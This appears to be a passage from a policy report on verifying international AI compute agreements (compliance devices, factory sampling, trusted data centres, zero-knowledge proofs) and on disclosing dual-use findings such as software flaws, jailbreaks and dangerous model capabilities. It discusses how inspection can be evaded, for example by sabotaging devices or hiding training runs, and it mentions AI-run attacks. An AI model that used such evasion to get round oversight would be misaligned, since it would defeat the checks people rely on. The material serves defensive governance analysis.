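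Rivals could design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would accept a result only if the two processors' outputs matched. They could also put the chip in several nested cases, each from a different side. This duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable. But if the device locks whenever the outputs differ, either side might be able to shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

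Inspectors would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of one device in 1,000. If someone has sabotaged *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

| Sabotaged devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which needs many sabotaged devices, but a very poor one against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a spy might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would miss it 99.9% of the time. A developer could reasonably accept these devices as evidence about a rival's chips and still refuse to have them on its own chips.

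Current hardware does not yet allow this kind of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Nvidia's confidential computing is better suited to checking a single chip than a whole leading training run.

### A data centre that both sides trust

If inspectors check declared work by rerunning samples of it, the computers that rerun the samples need protection from both sides. The inspected government fears that the inspectors will take its code and data, while the inspectors fear that the government will tamper with the computers so that every job appears to match what was declared.

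A neutral organisation could run the data centre, but both governments would have to believe that it would report cheating and keep everything else secret. The UN commission that inspected Iraq was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence reportedly penetrated it. A cautious government might therefore prefer a small data centre on its own territory, with guards from both sides at every door. The government's data would never leave the country, and the foreign guards could watch for tampering. Both sides would still have to examine the hardware for hidden flaws, as they would with compliance devices.

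This arrangement suits commercial work better than military work. A hospital group might let a secure computer repeat one of its jobs if the only output were "match" or "no match". An army is unlikely to send its targeting software to a building with foreign guards, however good the security is, so its work would have to count as unchecked.

Suppose the army uses 500 of the 10,000 H100s in a shared data centre. Those 500 chips would take more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, so an agreement with that limit could exempt them from inspection. But they could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so under that lower limit the inspectors would have to see the army's work or assume it had broken the limit.

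### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley argues that better technology can make such inspections harder, because the software that spots a banned training run can also find other things in the same data. For example, a series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by combining either with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use, and could return to the stored data years later with better AI.

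He describes a loop in which a government that fears these inferences hands over less data. Its rival becomes less certain that the first government is keeping the agreement, and politicians who dislike the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. The demand makes the first government more fearful.

The mechanism is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is limited. The factory sensor in the 1987 missile treaty gave inspectors what they needed while protecting other secrets. Coe and Vaynman also credit better spy satellites for the success of missile talks that had failed in 1964. But both examples concern objects that inspectors could count, and neither involved software that could reinterpret old data. In the simplified model, a new tool helps if it raises the chance of catching cheats more than it raises the value of what else the inspectors learn. Daley gives reasons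 to think AI will raise both, but no evidence about which will rise faster.

Some of the spying he describes would happen even without an agreement, because any government can already buy satellite pictures and read job advertisements. The added risk from an agreement depends on what its data reveals beyond these sources, which could be a lot for detailed usage records and very little for a yearly count of chips.

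Daley's argument depends on both governments wanting some warning of the other's progress. He thinks a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would have no incentive to join. Coe and Vaynman's model gives more reason for hope, because in it the other side can offer concessions in return for restraint. But if China or the United States expected a permanent lead, it is hard to imagine what the other could offer that would be worth as much.

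### Separating the proof from the secret

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic than Daley and argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Much of this optimism depends on cryptography, especially *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

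A standard illustration uses two balls and a colour-blind inspector. The owner claims that the balls are different colours, but they look identical to the inspector. He hides them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The owner says whether he swapped them. If the balls were really the same colour, the owner would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

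(1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

The inspector becomes convinced that the colours differ but does not learn what they are. In principle, a data centre could similarly prove that all the jobs in its records stayed below a limit without revealing any of them.

Such a proof covers only what is in the records, so someone still has to count chips in case the operator never connected some of them to the system. Proofs for very large computations are also not yet practical. The designers of the guarded environment for network taps would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable". *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems' answers, cites mathematical limits on how short some proofs can be, even without a need for privacy.

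If the proofs became practical, they would address part of Daley's objection. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to leak a model. If the data centre sent its answer at the same time every day, whether or not anything had happened, the timing would reveal nothing about its experiments.

Cryptography can't help when the agreement requires a party to reveal the secret itself. Under Daley's imagined agreement, each side must declare its large training runs in advance. A rival wants to know about those runs because they are an early sign of a more powerful model, and a developer wants to hide them for the same reason. Less frequent reporting would protect the developer, but the reports could come too late. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at 40% of full speed, so a monthly report might arrive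 after the run had finished and someone had copied the model.

Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't establish filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state.

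He also recommends that rivals test monitoring systems together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty banning all such tests used ideas they had developed. Their work took two decades, which is too slow for AI. Testing could start sooner in a commercial data centre with no military customers. One team would try to hide a training run while another tried to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment. Both governments could then see how often each team succeeded before giving inspectors access to military chips.

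## How much should be published about dual-use findings?

Treaty inspectors report to a government, but a researcher who finds something dangerous in a program or an AI model can tell its maker, a regulator or the whole world. Publication can't be undone, so the choice matters, and the best one depends on what the researcher has found:

| Finding | Who can act on it | Who can misuse it | How long secrecy helps |
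|---|---|---|---|
| A software vulnerability | The maker, then everyone who has to install the patch | Anyone who can reach an unpatched system | Until most users have patched or attackers find the flaw themselves |
| A jailbreak | The model's developer, and rivals whose models have the same weakness | Anyone with an account | Until the developer blocks it |
| A new model capability | Governments and defenders who need to prepare | Rival developers, thieves, and attackers choosing a model | Until other models catch up |
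| A developer's security measures | Auditors, regulators and customers | Thieves and spies | Hardly at all for a general description, but for years for the details |

After a fix is released, publishing a jailbreak is usually safer than publishing a software flaw. The developer can block the jailbreak for every customer at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. Open-weight models are an exception, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

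For security measures, the level of detail matters most. A thief gains little from reading that two employees must approve access to a model's weights, but a lot from learning their names.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish flaws. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe two camps in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws to force defenders to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the maker privately, allow time for a patch and publish later. Most large companies and government agencies now favour responsible disclosure, which they usually call coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

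Suppose a student finds the missing check in the hospital scheduling program. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets out five steps that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) follows in such cases:

1. CISA receives the student's report, checks whether the flaw seems real and looks for duplicates.
2. CISA and the company work out how the flaw operates and how much harm it could do.
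3. The company develops a patch, and CISA stays in contact with it.
4. Where necessary, the hospitals get time to test and install the patch before any announcement.
5. CISA, the company and the student publish at the same time.

The student can also go straight to the company. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, advises companies to acknowledge a report within a few days, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and let the finder check the patch. The finder should exploit the flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, so the student shouldn't copy any patient records.

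A publication deadline stops a company from ignoring a report. If a company doesn't respond, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to contact it, even without a patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If a company meets that deadline, Google waits another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the details. For example, if the patch comes out on day 47, Google publishes on day 77.

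Attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so releasing it ends part of the secrecy early. The 30-day wait mainly holds back attackers who can't do this themselves, and AI models that can do it for them make the wait less useful. Australia's cyber agency has seen attackers exploit some flaws within 48 hours of a patch or advisory, according to iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites*. On the 30-day schedule from the hospital example, half the servers would still be vulnerable when Google's researchers published.

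Companies sometimes try to avoid this by fixing a flaw without mentioning it. CISA's guide advises against these "silent fixes" because users are much less likely to install an update if they don't know it matters. Skilled attackers can still find the flaw by studying the changed code, so the secrecy mostly hides it from the users it is supposed to protect.

Attackers already know about some flaws. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. That average presumably covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't mean that attackers are ahead on most flaws.

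### Too many flaws for the deadline

The 90-day deadline makes sense only if the maker is able to write a patch in time. Increasingly, the volunteers who maintain open-source software are not. They say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them, and they can't safely delete the reports unread because some are "startlingly accurate", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Anthropic's figures show how far behind the patches have fallen. All 1,596 flaws that it had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026 had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November fixed flaws from that group, at least

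1,596 − 629 = 967

of that group had gone well past 90 days with no known patch. The true number of dangerous flaws may be lower. VulnCheck notes that 1,129 of the May reports went out unchecked, and some of those may be mistaken.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company normally aims to publish details of a flaw after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. Applying that rule strictly would have meant publishing details of hundreds of unpatched flaws by late August. Anthropic allows itself exceptions. In May, Help Net Security reported that the company was still withholding details of a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, even though a patch was already out. An attacker could have used the flaw to create a convincing fake website for a bank.

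Anthropic also promises to send maintainers only as many reports as they can handle. This is considerate, but it creates a gap in the policy, because the 90 days don't begin until Anthropic reports the flaw. VulnCheck calculated from the May figures that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its list of roughly 23,000 possible flaws. By November the list had grown to nearly 38,000. At the rate since May, reporting the rest would take more than four years, although many entries may turn out to be harmless or too minor to report.

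Other people can find the same flaws while they wait in the queue. The table below assumes that attackers have a fixed chance each month of finding a particular flaw on their own:

| Chance of discovery each month | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

The monthly rates are invented, but better models should push the real rate up. With better models, maintainers need longer deadlines because they have more to fix, but users need shorter ones because vulnerabilities don't stay secret as long. No deadline resolves this conflict. More people to write patches would help with both problems, and so would models that write patches good enough for a maintainer to accept quickly.

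Finders can also publish part of the information early. Since July 2025, Google's researchers have announced the company and product concerned, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) announced the change for the team as a trial. He argued that it wouldn't help attackers because the team still withholds technical details and exploit code, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. The argument is weaker now that attackers can use an AI model to look for flaws in any product named in a notice. But when nearly every product has unpatched flaws, a notice tells attackers little they wouldn't have guessed.

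Silverstripe, a New Zealand company whose website software is used by banks and government agencies, did something similar in November 2026. It warned users five days before releasing two critical patches so they could have programmers ready. Such a short warning seems well worth the risk, because it helps users install the patch in the first hours after release, when speed matters most.

Anthropic has also relaxed its disclosure rules for Glasswing partners. Partners originally had to keep their findings within the programme, partly because some had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. That rule could have left two partners working separately on the same flaw. In May 2026, Anthropic began allowing partners to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards (Reuters, via Quartz, 2026).

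### Disclosing what a model can do

A developer may discover that a new model can break into networks long before anyone outside the company knows. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a reporting system for such discoveries, based loosely on the one for software flaws. It has three roles:

- Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a dangerous capability.
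- A coordinator in the US government collects the reports and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders, mainly government agencies with responsibility for a particular risk, study the reports and prepare a response.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government helps the developer use it to protect critical infrastructure. Two years after the paper, Anthropic did much the same with Project Glasswing, but it chose most of the defenders itself.

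O'Brien and colleagues recommend that Congress appoint the coordinator and strengthen the rules on what developers must report. They also want developers to set up a way for outside researchers to report capabilities. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague duty to report could lead cautious companies to flood the coordinator with trivial findings, and others to stay silent because they aren't sure the law would protect them.

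The comparison with software is limited because nobody can patch a capability. The company behind the scheduling program can add the missing check, but a developer who learns that its model writes good exploits can only restrict the model. Defenders still have to fix every flaw it might find, and an early warning is useful only if they can fix them in time. If open models follow closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a report loses about half its value when an official takes three months to act on it.

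### The clearinghouse of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up two separate systems that cover parts of this proposal.

One is for models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, and this part deals only with computer security, so it is narrower than what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

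Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most capable models. It also says it will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publication.

The other system is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it. It screens AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them.

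Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch were sceptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon University team behind VINCE couldn't afford enough analysts, and that without more funding, reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting to software makers first. He thought the government could do more good by telling people about flaws and how to respond to them, especially operators of industrial systems who can't simply install a patch.

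The clearinghouse is also an attractive target. Moussouris asked why a spy would break into more than a thousand software projects when one database held all their unpatched flaws. CISA warns in its own guide that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Someone has to compare reports to remove duplicates, but the database's operators could keep only the details needed for that and delete the exploit code once the maker has it.

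Some people who find flaws may worry that the government will use their reports to attack other countries. US agencies have a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own operations. CISA says the reports it collects under its disclosure policy don't go through that process, which is an important protection. It is less clear what happens to flaws that the NSA or the Pentagon discovers while working with the clearinghouse.

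Companies have legal worries too. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised them to check whether a 2015 law would protect them from lawsuits over information they share through Gold Eagle. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of wasted effort if it filters reports well. But Lorenc says that checking reports is no longer the hardest part, because companies have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. Moussouris suggested recording a baseline so that people could later see whether the clearinghouse had helped. The best measure would probably be how long users stay exposed, since the clearinghouse could process more reports without making anyone safer.

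### Openness and its limits

Publication lets other people check a claim. VulnCheck thinks the severity scores for flaws Claude found are inflated, but it couldn't work out why because Anthropic hadn't published the measurements behind them. Similarly, if Anthropic had published Amazon's jailbreak once the new classifier blocked it, independent researchers could have repeated the company's tests on other models.

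Publicity also pushes companies to fix flaws. A company that can keep a flaw secret forever has little reason to spend money on fixing it, and customers can't choose a safer supplier if they never learn that the flaw remains unfixed. Cryptographers go further and argue that a good system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer needs a better way to protect its model weights if the current protection would fail once outsiders learned its general design.

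The case for restricting a finding is stronger than the case for publishing it when the information is ready to use and the fix is slow. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. Publishing an exploit for an old hospital device that may never receive a patch gives attackers a tool that may work for the life of the device, and gives the hospital almost nothing it can use.

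Much of the information outsiders need to hold a company accountable is of little use to attackers, however. Outsiders can judge a company by how many flaws it knows about, how long each has gone unfixed and how it calculated their severity, without seeing any exploit code. The arguments for openness therefore justify publishing far more statistics than most companies do, but not publishing every technical detail immediately.

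### Review before publication

Research on AI agents that carry out attacks is harder to handle this way, because the tool itself may be the main result. Happe and colleagues argue that nobody can fully predict what an agent will decide, how much damage it might do, or who will be able to use it, whereas older security tools usually had only one of these problems. For example, Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but its operators still chose the targets and worked from a fixed set of attacks.

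Happe and colleagues apply the biologists' category of "dual-use research of concern" to this work. They suggest that institutional review boards, which already judge the ethics of research, could assess how far a new security model might spread dangerous abilities before publication. Under their proposal, researchers would test the most dangerous systems, such as a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, only in isolation and wouldn't release them openly. They also argue that designers should withhold a tool if it helps attackers significantly more than defenders.

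They acknowledge that this conflicts with the security field's tradition of open release, and that different ethical theories lead to different conclusions about it. Criminals can remove safeguards from open code, as they can from open weights. But keeping code closed offers less protection than it used to, because AI models can turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

The misuse they have in mind has already begun. They cite JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation that they describe as the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI model. Someone also used an open-source agent framework to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

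Review boards would have trouble judging future risk. Researchers usually publish the program that gives an agent its tools and instructions, but not the language model it runs on. One such program, cochise, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the newer models that appeared around November 2025. A board that had approved cochise a year earlier based on its test results would have badly underestimated what people could later do with it.

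Boards also have authority only over researchers at their own institutions, so a company or hobbyist can quickly publish a similar agent without review. Happe and colleagues point out that an attacker needs an expensive laboratory to use a published method in biology, a barrier that computing lacks. Review could still prevent some careless releases from universities, and it would add little work if boards examined only research that makes attacks much cheaper or more capable. A board could ask for tests with the strongest model available, then let researchers publish their results while giving the working program only to vetted defenders.

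### Summaries, delays and confidential reports

Someone who doesn't want to publish everything immediately has three main alternatives:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary | Everyone can read it at once | The company decides what to leave out |
| Full release after a delay | Outsiders can eventually check the evidence | The delay may end before the fix is ready |
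| A confidential report to a regulator | It can include details that would help a thief | The public has to trust the regulator |

Delayed release suits software flaws and jailbreaks, because a fix eventually makes most of the details safe to publish. The delay should have a limit that the company under scrutiny can't extend on its own. Anthropic says it supports the right of outside researchers to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them not to reveal that one even exists until it gives written permission. A fixed date would better protect researchers if a company never replied.

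Confidential reports suit security measures better, because the details stay sensitive for as long as the developer uses those measures. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and requires officials to protect trade secrets. A regulator can ask which servers hold the weights and who has access to them, which no company should publish. But officials need enough expertise to notice a bad answer, and they need good security, because a thief could use their files to find where each developer was weakest.

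New capabilities probably need both a confidential report and a public summary. The government and a few defenders should get the test results early, and by the time the model is released, everyone else should know roughly what it can do. A hospital, for example, needs to know that a model has broken into a simulated network, so that the hospital can decide whether monthly patching is still safe, but it doesn't need the prompts that were used.
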